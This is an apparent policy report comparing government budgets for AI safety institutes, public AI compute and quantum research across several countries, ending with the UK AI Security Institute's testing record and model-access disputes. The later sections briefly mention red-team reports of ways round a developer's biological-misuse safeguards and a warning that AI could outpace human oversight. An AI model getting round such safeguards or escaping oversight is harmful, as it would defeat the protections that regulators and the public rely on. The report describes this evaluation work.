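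Australia's public spending on AI compute is harder to estimate. In 2017 and 2018, the federal government promised A$70 million for new equipment to each of the country's two main public supercomputing centres, NCI in Canberra and Pawsey in Perth. Those machines serve science in general, and the money predates the current AI race. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government relied mainly on private companies to build data centres. Without a recent compute total, the 16 to 1 ratio covers only one quantum deal, and a full Australian ratio would be higher.

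### India's ₹20 crore

In March 2024 India's cabinet approved about ₹10,372 crore (a crore is 10 million) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme. Compute was the largest part, at about ₹4,563 crore. The "safe and trusted AI" part reportedly got about ₹20 crore, or 0.2% of the total, so compute got about 228 times as much.

The National Quantum Mission, which the cabinet had approved a year earlier, is worth about ₹6,004 crore over eight years. The periods differ, so yearly averages are needed:

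- compute: about ₹913 crore a year
- quantum: about ₹750 crore a year
- safe and trusted AI: about ₹4 crore a year

India spends roughly 416 times as much on compute and quantum computing together as on AI safety. If the reported safety figure is incomplete, India would still need to be spending about ₹52 crore a year on safety, 13 times that figure, to match Canada's ratio of 32 to 1.

The figures probably omit some spending. The IndiaAI Safety Institute, which the government announced in January 2025, works through universities and other partner organisations, whose own budgets may cover some of the staff and equipment. ₹20 crore also buys more research in India than it would in Britain or the US, though the compute and quantum programmes also get more for what they spend on salaries.

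The compute money is a subsidy, so the state doesn't own most of the chips. Private providers supply the GPUs, and the government pays up to 40% of the price for start-ups, universities and other approved users. Davies and Vipra put the GPU subsidies at $600 million in 2024, slightly more than the value of ₹4,563 crore at the time, and noted that users may not resell the computing time. If the government always paid 40%, its ₹4,563 crore would support about ₹11,400 crore of computing, with users paying the rest.

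A subsidy also costs the government nothing until somebody uses it, and the mission has spent much more slowly than planned. The government budgeted ₹2,000 crore for the whole mission in 2025–26, later cut this to ₹800 crore, and budgeted ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27. If it spends those last two amounts, the two-year total will be ₹1,800 crore, compared with about ₹4,150 crore if the five-year total were spread evenly. The actual ratio of compute to safety spending could therefore be well below the announced one, but only if safety spending has stayed closer to plan than compute spending.

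### How a host institution hides part of the cost

Japan, South Korea and Singapore each put their safety body inside an existing organisation. This is a quick way to start, because the host already has offices, lawyers, computers and a payroll. But it is hard to tell from the budget what the body costs, because the host pays for things that a separate institute would have to buy.

Staff on loan have the biggest effect. A hypothetical Japanese institute might have 30 full-time people, each costing ¥15 million a year. It employs 10 directly, and the other 20 are on loan from ministries and research agencies that still pay them. The institute's accounts would show ¥150 million for staff, but the public would be paying ¥450 million, so a safety ratio based on the accounts would be three times too high. If the host also provides free offices and computing, the gap between the accounts and the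 public cost is even larger.

Counting the host's whole budget as safety spending makes the opposite error and overstates the total, as it also would for France's INESIA. A laboratory's ordinary budget may also pay the people who run a supercomputer, but this affects the ratio less, because a few salaries add little to the price of a supercomputer but may be most of the cost of a safety body.

### Japan

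Japan's AI Safety Institute began work in early 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that also handles cyber security. The government had not disclosed the institute's funding by mid-2024, according to OMFIF's *National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus*. Several ministries share the work, so the funding may come from more than one source.

Public budgets may not show the institute's full cost. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* reports that many of the institute's members, including some of its leaders, work there part-time and keep their jobs in industry. The executive director, Akiko Murakami, came from the insurer Sompo Japan. If companies pay for some of these hours, that spending doesn't appear in any public budget. The arrangement could also create conflicts of interest, since the institute may one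 day have to judge the products of its members' employers.

Japan's government support for compute goes mostly to companies. In April 2024 the economy ministry offered five firms up to ¥72.5 billion to build AI supercomputers, with the internet company Sakura due to get the largest share. This figure covers a single round of subsidies and excludes the state's own research machines, so it is a minimum for public spending on compute.

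People often cite a much larger number instead. In November 2024 the government set out a plan for more than ¥10 trillion of support for AI and computer chips by fiscal 2030. A lot of this was for chip factories, and part of it would be investments and loan guarantees, so the number has the same problem as the PsiQuantum deal on a much bigger scale.

Japan's late-2024 supplementary budget included about ¥1.05 trillion for research on next-generation chips and quantum computers. This seems to be the source of the $7.4 billion quantum programme that articles and industry reports have credited to Japan, though chip research probably took most of the money. Without figures for the safety body or for quantum alone in that budget, any ratio of safety to quantum spending in Japan would be a guess.

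### South Korea

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state-funded laboratory. The institute has no widely reported budget separate from ETRI's.

Compute spending is much easier to see. The government's 2025 supplementary budget provided about ₩1.46 trillion for about 13,000 advanced GPUs. That is ₩112 million per chip, far more than the $30,000 assumed earlier, partly because these chips are newer and the price includes servers and installation. The 2026 budget paid for another 15,000. Quantum research received about ₩198 billion in 2025, and a 2023 plan sets a target of at least ₩3 trillion by 2035, including private investment.

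South Korea's government planned for a safety institute of about 30 people. If each cost ₩200 million a year, including equipment and overheads, the institute would cost roughly ₩6 billion a year. The ratio of the whole 2025 GPU purchase to that amount is 243 to 1, or 49 to 1 if the purchase is spread over five years, a reasonable working life for the chips. Adding quantum research raises the five-year figure by 33, to 82 to 1. The cost per person is a guess, but it would have to be more than twice as high to bring South Korea down to Canada's ratio, even without the chips bought in 2026.

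### Singapore

Singapore chose its Digital Trust Centre, at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI safety body. Digital Watch lists a grant of $50 million starting in October 2022. Other reports put the centre's funding at S$10 million a year, which fits a grant of S$50 million over five years.

The grant is older than the safety institute. The centre began with broader research on trust in digital technology, such as ways to analyse data without exposing personal details, and became the AI Safety Institute in May 2024. If it spent the grant evenly, it had used about S$16 million of the S$50 million by then. Some of the rest may still pay for the older work, so S$10 million a year could overstate safety spending. The university may also be covering other costs, such as buildings and part of the professors' time, which would add to the total.

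In its 2024 budget, the government promised more than S$1 billion over five years for AI computing, skills and industry, but gave no separate figure for compute. It also announced close to S$300 million over five years for quantum technology. Together these come to about S$260 million a year, or 26 times the centre's funding. The ratio for compute and quantum alone must be lower, because part of the S$1 billion pays for training people and helping companies.

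In January 2026 Singapore committed at least another S$1 billion to public AI research up to 2030. Some of this money will fund research on responsible AI, so the centre's grant may soon be a small part of the country's spending on safety research.

### The six countries side by side

In the table, "announced" includes sums that a cabinet has approved, and "budgeted" means the sum was in a budget. None of the totals measures actual spending. The closest is CIFAR's C$2.4 million, which was awarded to researchers who may not have spent it all yet.

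| Country | Safety body | Public compute | Quantum programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | C$50m over five years (budgeted); C$50m more, no period given (announced) | C$2.13bn, five-year programmes (budgeted); C$700m more (announced) | C$334.3m over five years (budgeted) |
| Australia | A$29.9m, probably over four years (announced) | No recent national total | A$940m for PsiQuantum in shares, loans and grants, half from Queensland (announced) |
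| India | About ₹20 crore over five years (announced) | ₹4,563 crore over five years (announced) | ₹6,004 crore over eight years (announced) |
| Japan | Not disclosed as of mid-2024 | Up to ¥72.5bn in subsidies to five firms (announced) | Part of ¥1.05tn shared with chip research (budgeted) |
| South Korea | No separate figure; inside ETRI | ₩1.46tn for GPUs in 2025 (budgeted) | About ₩198bn in 2025 (budgeted) |
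| Singapore | About S$10m a year (announced) | Part of more than S$1bn over five years for AI (budgeted) | Nearly S$300m over five years (announced) |

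## How can the figures of different countries be compared?

AISI's budget is £60 million a year, and CAISI's is at most $10 million in fiscal 2026. In cash terms, AISI's budget is about eight times CAISI's, and relative to the size of each country's economy it is about 60 times CAISI's. The cash comparison is the better guide to how much testing each body can do, while the comparison relative to the economy shows how much of its income each country has set aside for this work.

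### From announcements to comparable figures

A fair comparison takes six steps:

1. Fix the years, and count only the part of each sum that falls within them.
2. Divide each sum by the number of years it covers, unless the government publishes yearly figures.
3. Remove overlaps, such as a project that appears both on its own and inside a larger package.
4. Separate public money from private, and national money from local or EU money.
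5. Convert everything into one currency.
6. Scale the result by GDP, population or total public spending on AI, if the question calls for it.

Comparing budgets for the same year is still only approximate, because the British financial year starts in April and the American one in October. AISI's 2026–27 budget and CAISI's fiscal 2026 budget have just six months in common. This hardly matters while both budgets are flat, but it can distort the comparison a lot in a year when one of them jumps. Inflation also reduces the value of later payments in long programmes. If prices rise by 2% a year, the last payment of a ten-year programme buys about 16% less than the first.

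Currencies can be converted at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity (PPP), which reflects what money buys in each country. Reuters converted the £600 million October package into $800 million, or about 75 pence to the dollar. But about 67 pence buys in Britain what a dollar buys in the US, so AISI's £60 million is worth $80 million at the market rate and about $90 million at PPP. The choice matters more for poorer countries. India's ₹4 crore a year for safe and trusted AI is less than $0.5 million at the market rate and roughly $2 million at PPP.

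Neither rate suits a whole budget. PPP works for rent and most salaries, but imported equipment costs much the same everywhere. In 2022 a Beijing quantum institute paid 18 million yuan for three refrigerators from the manufacturer Bluefors, according to MERICS (2024), a German institute that studies China. Low Chinese wages did not reduce the price. The same is true of GPUs, and to some extent of AI researchers who could move to San Francisco, so the true value of a safety body's budget probably lies between the figures the two rates give.

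The right scale depends on the question. Unscaled spending shows what a body can do, because testing a frontier model takes about as many people and chips in London as in Washington. Dividing by GDP shows what share of its income a country commits. Dividing by population shows what the work costs each resident, which is easy to explain to taxpayers but makes any poor country's spending look small. Dividing by total public spending on AI shows how a government splits its AI money, much as the safety ratio does.

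### AISI and CAISI

The table assumes a GDP of about £3 trillion for Britain and $31 trillion for the US, and populations of about 70 million and 340 million.

| Measure | AISI | CAISI | AISI as a multiple of CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget, market exchange rate | $80m | $10m | 8 |
| Yearly budget, PPP | $90m | $10m | 9 |
| Per resident | $1.14 | 3 cents | 39 |
| Per million of GDP | £20 | 32 cents | 62 |

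Comparing budgets as shares of GDP needs no exchange rate, since each country's budget and GDP are in the same currency. To match AISI's share of UK GDP, the US would have to give CAISI about $620 million a year, more than six times the $100 million in Obernolte's withdrawn amendment.

The result also depends on what counts as safety work. If all $56 million of NIST's AI work is included, Britain's lead shrinks to 1.4 times in cash terms and 11 times relative to GDP. This comparison understates Britain's lead, because it adds related American work without adding any British equivalent.

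AISI's extra £120 million widens the gap, but by how much depends on the period, which the government has not given.

| How the government spends the £120m | AISI's yearly budget | Multiple of CAISI, cash | Multiple of CAISI, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet included | £60m | 8 | 62 |
| Over ten years | £72m | 10 | 74 |
| Averaged over the four-year Spending Review | £90m | 12 | 93 |
| Over three years | £100m | 13 | 103 |
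| Over two years | £120m | 16 | 124 |

These multiples are based on a CAISI budget of $10 million, but the new British money may not arrive until April 2027. By then Congress may have approved the $27 million that the administration requested. With that budget for CAISI and £100 million a year for AISI, the cash multiple would fall to 5 and the GDP multiple to 38. Both would be lower than they are now, even though AISI's budget would have grown by two-thirds. A decision in Congress about $17 million can therefore change the comparison more than a British decision about £120 million.

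The same method works for other countries whose safety spending is known or can be estimated. The dollar figures below use rounded market rates.

| Country or bloc | Yearly safety budget | In dollars | Per million of GDP, own currency |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | £60m | $80m | 20 |
| Singapore | S$10m | $8m | 13 |
| Canada | C$10m | $7m | 3 |
| Australia | A$7.5m | $5m | 2.7 |
| EU institutions | €10.8m (estimate) | $13m | 0.6 |
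| US | up to $10m | $10m | 0.3 |
| India | ₹4 crore | under $0.5m | 0.1 |

Canada's figure doubles if the institute's new C$50 million also covers five years. The US ranks third in cash and sixth relative to GDP, while Singapore ranks second relative to GDP with a smaller budget than the US CAISI's. But scaling by GDP makes small countries rank higher, because any institute needs a minimum budget to operate. At the US CAISI's share of GDP, Singapore would spend about S$250,000 a year, enough for one or two researchers.

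### Two rankings of safety institutes

The Centre for Future Generations compiled the best-known early survey of these budgets in 2024, using public documents and interviews with institute staff and other researchers. It reported each sum as announced. Britain had £100 million, the US $10 million for 2024/25, the EU €46.5 million to set up its AI Office, and Singapore a grant from 2022. Canada's C$50 million covered five years. The survey correctly concluded that Britain led, but the sums did not show by how much.

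Britain's £100 million was the most confusing figure. The summary table in the Centre for Future Generations' survey described it as "funding secured until 2030", which sounds like a single sum that had to last until then. Spread over the seven financial years from 2023–24 to 2029–30, that would be about £14 million a year. Further down, the survey described the £100 million as an initial investment and added that Britain had promised to maintain its yearly 2024/25 funding until 2030. A reader who combined the two descriptions could take £100 million to be the yearly amount, which would total £700 million.

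If the £100 million was start-up money for two years, the promised yearly sum was about £50 million, close to what AISI has now. At the exchange rate of the time, about $1.30 to the pound, that would have been 6.5 times the American budget. The single-pot reading, which made Britain's budget less than twice the American one, and the yearly reading, which made it 13 times as large, are both wrong.

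The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, converted the survey's totals into dollars in *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (September 2024) and ranked the US behind Britain, the EU, Canada and Singapore. The ranking compared up to $10 million of US funding for one year with sums that other governments would spend over several years. The paper also described the $10 million as authorised, though Congress had appropriated it.

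The Center for AI Policy knew that the funding periods differed, so it also compared yearly figures. It had no period for the EU's money and assumed five years, which gave the EU about $10 million a year, the same as the US. Canada and Singapore had about $7 million each. The Center called the US position in this comparison "middling at best". The US was no longer last, so the article's title is accurate only for the totals.

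The group made a stronger argument by comparing the yearly budgets with private investment in AI, which is far larger in the US than in any of the other countries. This shows how much public testing there is for each dollar of AI development, a sensible measure if most of the models that need testing are American. The article also pointed out that Tom Brady, the retired American footballer, earned nearly four times the institute's budget as a television commentator, a comparison that at least used yearly sums for both.

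### What governments spend on AI as a whole

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers all public spending on AI, not just safety. For the US it counts about $20.4 billion between 2013 and 2024:

- $15.9 billion in grants
- $3.9 billion in contracts
- $650 million in "other transaction agreements", a flexible kind of deal that agencies often use for prototypes

The total for European countries, including Britain, is about $3.7 billion. Britain accounts for $1.6 billion of that, Germany for $505 million and France for $320 million.

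The European total contains only contracts, because data on grants is not consistently available there. The comparable American figure, for contracts and other transaction agreements, is about $4.6 billion. Like for like, the US outspends Europe by about 1.2 to 1, compared with 5.5 to 1 if the full American total is used. Relative to GDP, Britain would be well ahead of the US on this measure.

Even that comparison is shaky, since the two datasets measure different stages of spending. The American data records obligations, the sums that agencies have legally committed. Many European contracts are framework agreements, which set terms for future purchases and a maximum budget. If a ministry signs a framework agreement worth up to £50 million and buys £10 million of services, the European data shows £50 million. Stanford HAI presents the two sets of results separately for this reason, and a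 ratio between them would be unreliable.

The report's headline compares amounts from different lengths of time. It sets the $20.4 billion that the US government invested over 12 years against $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 alone, a ratio of 14 to 1. US public spending in 2024 was about $5.9 billion, which gives a ratio of 49 to 1 against the 2025 private figure. The headline therefore greatly understates the gap between public and private investment.

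With these totals, each safety body's funding can be expressed as a share of its country's public AI spending. The US AI Safety Institute's $10 million for fiscal 2024 was about 0.17% of the $5.9 billion in public AI spending that year. AISI's £240 million is 12% of the £2 billion that the Spending Review allocated to AI, about 70 times the American share. But the British total leaves out most research grants. Adding UKRI's £1.6 billion for AI, some of which may already be in the £2 billion, cuts AISI's share to about 7%, roughly 40 times the American share.

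### Why federal AI research is hard to track

The American total is uncertain. SCSP (2024), a think tank that studies technology and national security, put federal spending on AI research and development at roughly $3 billion a year, about half of Stanford's figure for 2024. With the lower total, the safety institute's share doubles to 0.33%.

The two totals measure different things. Stanford's includes AI products and services that agencies buy for their own use, and the Defense Department accounts for about three-quarters of the contract money. But the grants alone came to $5.05 billion in 2024, so contracts can't explain the whole difference. The way Stanford counts grants probably also contributes. Once AI first appears in an award, all later obligations under that award count as AI spending. A cancer study that adds some image recognition could count in full from then on, even if most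 of the money pays for nurses and laboratory work. The Department of Health and Human Services provides about 40% of the grant money, so the effect on the total could be large.

SCSP blames poor reporting by US federal agencies, which have no standard way to report their AI funding and often publish late or inaccurate figures. The work is also spread across more than 200 research programmes and 40 testbeds, which are facilities for trying out new systems. Each agency has to decide how much of a general programme, such as one for scientific computing, counts as AI.

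Stopgap budgets also make comparison harder, because a continuing resolution usually extends funding for a whole account without setting an amount for each programme inside it. SCSP therefore relied partly on agencies' budget requests to reconstruct five years of funding. Requests usually have more detail than final budgets, but Congress often rejects them, so a trend drawn from them may show what presidents wanted instead of what agencies spent.

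### Tallies of quantum funding

The consulting firm McKinsey produces the most widely used tally of national quantum funding. *Global Quantum Funding* (2024), published in Optics & Photonics News, relied mainly on that tally to chart every country or region that had announced at least $1 billion of public investment by the end of 2023. It also compared each total with the size of that country's or region's economy.

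According to the accompanying notes, the figures are approximate and may cover different periods, which seriously limits comparisons between countries. Britain announced £2.5 billion for quantum in March 2023, so a tally of announcements up to the end of that year can include all of it, even though the programme only began in 2024 and runs for ten years. The full £2.5 billion is 0.08% of one year's GDP, but the yearly cost is 0.008%. A country that spends the same amount but announces its funding one year at a time will appear to spend far less.

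The chart also gives the EU $9.8 billion. Only about $1 billion of that comes from the EU itself, according to Optics & Photonics News, and the rest comes from selected member states. The combined total is reasonable for comparing Europe with the US or China, but adding it to separate figures for Germany and France would be a mistake.

ECIPE, a think tank in Brussels, counts more than $40 billion of announced public investment from over 30 countries, with China first at $15 billion and the EU second at $10 billion. China's figure, which is disputed, makes up more than a third of the total. If the true figure is $4 billion, the total drops to about $29 billion and the EU moves into first place.

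Funding records would be a better basis for comparison than announcements, and some exist. The OECD's *An overview of national strategies and policies for quantum technologies* draws on a database of close to 250 policies in 40 countries and the EU. In a separate analysis of research funding by year, the OECD found that 2022 and 2023 accounted for over a third of the public quantum funding recorded between 2015 and 2023, compared with the 22% expected if funding had been the same every year. Funding grew quickly, so an average over the whole period understates what governments were spending by the end.

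### China's safety, compute and investment funds

China is the hardest country to include because it publishes no overall budget for AI safety, public compute or quantum technology, and much of the money comes from provinces, cities and state-owned companies.

China's closest counterpart to AISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which a group of universities, laboratories and think tanks launched in February 2025. Like France's INESIA, it is a network of existing organisations, and it has published no budget. Chinese researchers also receive state grants for work on AI safety, including from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, but there is no published total for these grants.

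China's GDP is about 140 trillion yuan, so it would need to spend 45 million yuan a year on AI safety to match CAISI's share of GDP, and 2.8 billion yuan to match AISI's. China may well have passed the lower figure through grants alone, since it is a small sum for a country with so many AI researchers. There is no public evidence of spending close to the higher figure.

On the capability side, SCSP reports that the Chinese government subsidises computing power and gives companies data for training models. Many of the subsidies are local, such as the 600 million yuan of computing vouchers that Shanghai announced in 2025. As with India's GPU subsidies, the actual cost depends on how much firms use them.

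Comparing the number of supercomputers in each country partly avoids the problem of secret spending. Stanford HAI lists 85 public or public-private AI supercomputers in China by 2025, compared with 44 in Europe and Central Asia and 41 in North America. But these counts don't reflect the size of the machines, so China could have the most machines without having the most public computing power.

China's largest recent announcements are for investment funds. The Jamestown Foundation's *Decade of Policy Support Drives Quantum Breakthroughs* reports that the National Venture Guidance Fund, launched in December 2025, is meant to mobilise 1 trillion yuan (about $146 billion). Three regional funds under it have 29.6 billion, 47.1 billion and 45.1 billion yuan, each with a target of 50 billion, according to CSIS's *Understanding China's Quest for Quantum Advancement*. At the launch, the regional funds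 signed letters of intent with 49 smaller funds and announced 27 direct investments.

Together the three regional funds have about $17.5 billion, more than the disputed estimate for all Chinese quantum funding. But this money also covers AI, chips and biotechnology, and China has not disclosed quantum's share, according to The Quantum Insider's *Quantum Strategies Are Converging As China Turns to Venture Capital Model*. That share is probably small, because the funds hold 11 times as much as the whole Chinese quantum sector had raised by mid-March 2026 (11.2 billion yuan, according to the Jamestown Foundation).

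### The $15 billion estimate for Chinese quantum funding

Reports on the quantum race often put China's public investment at about $15 billion. In 2022 McKinsey put it at $15.3 billion, compared with $7.2 billion for EU governments and $1.9 billion for the US, according to The Wire China (2025). PostQuantum's *The $15.3 Billion Number That Everyone Cites and Nobody Can Verify* reports that McKinsey presented the figure as a total of announced investments, based on press searches and expert interviews, and has not published a detailed method. The site's owner founded a quantum consultancy and believes that the West underestimates China, so the site's doubts about a high Chinese figure are not self-serving.

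Much of the $15 billion may come from a mistake about one laboratory. Many English-language reports say that China spent $10 billion on its national quantum laboratory in Hefei. The Wire China found that the provincial government put the first phase of construction at less than $1 billion, and MERICS gives a figure of 7 billion yuan, or about $1 billion. Researchers who looked for the $10 billion figure in Chinese-language media could not find it and suspected a translation error. Chinese counts large numbers in units of ten thousand and a hundred million, so it is easy to be wrong by a factor of ten when translating them into English.

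If the $15.3 billion includes that $10 billion, replacing it with the documented $1 billion leaves about $6 billion. This excludes the laboratory's running costs, which China doesn't publish. The OECD adds to the confusion by attributing up to $15 billion to the Hefei laboratory alone, while noting that nobody has reported what China actually spent. Anyone who treated that figure as the laboratory's budget and added it to the national estimate would get about $30 billion.

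Chinese scientists give much lower figures. According to PostQuantum, Lu Chao-Yang, a physicist at the Hefei laboratory, said in 2023 that the real sum was "maybe 25 percent" of $15 billion, or nearly $4 billion. Pan Jianwei, who heads the laboratory, co-wrote a 2019 article that put China's quantum research spending at about $84 million a year from 2016. A provincial newspaper had reported plans to spend nearly $3 billion a year on the laboratory alone, 35 times as much.

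Neither scientist is neutral. Lu complained in 2021 that researchers were "still waiting for the real money", and a low estimate supports the case for more funding. Lu and Pan may also know little about military projects or the budgets of other provinces. But the people who repeat the high figure have interests too. Olivier Ezratty, who wrote a book on quantum technologies, told The Wire China that American consultants and others exaggerate the Chinese threat because doing so justifies more investment in the US.

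Secrecy could also hide spending that no estimate includes. In *Vying for Quantum Supremacy*, a staff report for a commission that advises the US Congress, Federici (2025) writes that China restricts data sharing on most of its quantum research, which makes comparisons difficult. The commission assumes that China deliberately conceals its most advanced programmes. Actual spending could therefore exceed the top of the range, but this secrecy does not support the $15 billion figure in particular.

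Most of the reports that use the $15 billion figure for China seem to rely on McKinsey, so its repetition does not make it more reliable. MERICS repeats the figure but warns that the true amount is in question, and it could not verify another McKinsey figure of $150 billion. SCSP (2026) still uses roughly $15 billion for China up to late 2024 and compares it with about $6 billion in American government funding for quantum research over seven years.

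Estimates of American spending also vary. Chinese spending of about $15 billion is eight times American spending by McKinsey's 2022 figures, four times by MERICS's estimate, and 2.5 times by SCSP's figures. SCSP gives a period only for the American money, which covers seven years. The assumptions here are that the Chinese money also covers seven years and that China's GDP is about $19.5 trillion.

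| Estimate for China | Yearly average | Multiple of US spending, cash | Per $1 million of GDP (US: $28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 billion, the usual figure | $2.1bn | 2.5 | $110 |
| $6 billion, with the laboratory corrected | $0.9bn | 1 | $44 |
| $4 billion, close to Lu's estimate | $0.6bn | 0.7 | $29 |

In cash terms, China spends either far more than the US or slightly less, depending on which estimate is right. If the Chinese money covers a longer period, all three yearly averages are too high. Converting at purchasing power parity would nearly double the Chinese figures, but it would overstate spending on imported equipment.

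The table also leaves out company spending, which matters more here than in most comparisons. American firms such as Google and IBM pay for much of their country's quantum research, while Alibaba and Baidu closed their quantum computing teams in 2023, according to MERICS. State-owned companies are harder to classify. China Telecom put 3 billion yuan into a quantum subsidiary, according to PostQuantum, and whether that counts as public spending depends on whether the money came from the state or from the company's customers. Provincial spending also complicates the comparison, because the American figure covers federal spending but not state spending.

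Adding up purchases may eventually give a firmer figure for Chinese spending. Bérubé's *Taking a Look at China's Quantum Ecosystem* combines hundreds of procurement records from 2024 and 2025 that name suppliers, equipment, contract values and military buyers. Such records can't capture salaries or secret contracts, so their sum would be a minimum. But unlike the $15 billion figure, they cover known years and deals that buyers actually signed.

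## What has the money bought?

By March 2026 AISI had tested more than 30 advanced AI models, on budgets totalling about £166 million. It has given ministers early warning of what new models can do, but it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Britain's compute money had bought one large new AI supercomputer, which opened 22 months after the government announced it. The EU's first shared quantum computers arrived about two years late and are so small that a laptop can simulate them.

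### AISI's staff, tests and tools

AISI had more than 100 technical staff by January 2026, according to DSIT's progress update, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). DSIT had set up a recruitment team with headhunters from companies such as X and Google DeepMind, and it hired people who had worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. AISI still gives its technical staff as "over 100", so its growth since then is unclear. Even if each cost £200,000 a year with overheads, 100 technical staff would take up only a third of AISI's £60 million budget. The rest has to cover other staff, computing and grants.

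The organisation's leadership has been less stable. In December 2025 the director was Adam Beaumont, who had joined only a few months earlier (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*). By September 2026 Henry de Zoete had the job.

AISI's actual spending is hard to trace, so its budget is the best available measure of cost. The budget comes to £166 million over three years, assuming that the taskforce's original £100 million covered the first two and that AISI had £66 million in the third. Dividing that by 30 models gives about £5.5 million per model, which far overstates the cost of a test because the same money paid for research, grants and software. The number of models is also a poor measure of work, because asking a small model a few hundred questions counts the same as attacking a large one for weeks.

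Vulnerabilities found are a better measure, because a company can fix them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI's tests have found dozens in models before release. OpenAI said in September 2025 that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of ways round its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of the reports had led to fixes. Neither source shows how serious the flaws were or whether the companies would have found them anyway.

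Several other national safety institutes, including the American one, use AISI's testing software, Inspect, as do independent testers. Because it is free, each of them saves the cost of building its own. The Alignment Project's first grants are too recent to judge.

AISI also publishes general findings about AI. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, in December 2025, drew on two years of tests. DIGIT reported that models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. AISI has since compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones. On cyber tasks, recent open models did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. This gives ministers a rough deadline. Once a closed model can do something dangerous, the government may have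 only about half a year before criminals can download a model that does the same.

DSIT has no headline target for any of this work. In its annual report, it tracks its goal of "technology you can trust" with a single indicator, the percentage of adults who have recently encountered harmful content or behaviour online. None of its other headline indicators covers public compute or quantum technology.

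### What ministers did with the findings

In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos and found it substantially better at cyberattacks than any model it had tested before, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). On 15 April two ministers warned British businesses that AI models were becoming able to do work that had required rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in software (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, in *AI cyber threats*). Other governments also took an interest in the test, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

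It is hard to tell how much harm the warning prevented, because nobody has published figures on how many firms acted on it. The National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, but more attacks might have succeeded without the warning.

On 29 November AISI's directors sent the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, a letter, which the government published the next day. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They called it highly uncertain how far this would go, and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement (recursive self-improvement). They concluded that, on the current course, AI could advance faster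 than people's ability to oversee and control it, but said they remained highly uncertain about that too. Burnham read both passages to a committee of MPs, and their exchange is in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

The letter also cited AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete alone was doubling every eight months (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving even faster. Doubling every eight months makes the tasks nearly three times as long after a year, while doubling every five months makes them more than five times as long.

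Progress on cyber tasks does not by itself show that AI research is becoming automated. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, an explainer published with the letter, describes agents that write and run code, repair research systems and carry out experiments. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The institute adds that there are reasons progress could slow down as well as speed up.

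Burnham responded by creating a Cabinet committee on AI and promising to seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. AISI must publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to AI companies and other countries, which adds to its workload.

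The letter was not the only cause of this. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter was dated, and he told MPs that some people in the industry also thought governments should step in. But a prime minister who relies on AI companies for information about AI needs a team that can check it, and Britain has one in AISI.

### Access to models

AISI's access to unreleased models has always depended on the goodwill of AI companies. The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). At the Bletchley Park summit that November, companies agreed to have their models tested before release. Computer Weekly wrote that by the 2024 election, MPs were worried about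 reports that AISI couldn't get access to some models.

In June 2026 the arrangement seemed to be working. A minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations to have access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

AISI's access to new models broke down in September. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, and Burnham faced questions about it in the Commons (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). By 25 September Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The explanation quoted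 in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) was "because they're American companies". The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had since dropped the request (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*). The interruption lasted 17 days by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count.

AISI's budget was about eight times CAISI's at the time, but this made no difference. A bigger budget would have paid for more testers without giving them any unreleased models to test. AISI can still test a model after release, as any customer can, but by then the public is already using it, along with any flaws it has. If the model is open-weight, the developer can't recall it.

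Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models, as Ritchie notes in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. In office, Labour said it would put AISI on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The stated aim was to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with companies, so even that law might not have let the institute demand access to a model.

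### Should AISI have a different job?

MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee want the government to go further. Their *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British law, including no statutory powers to access models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop a release. The MPs praise AISI's work but point out that it is not a regulator. If AISI thinks a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees, the developer decides whether to release it.

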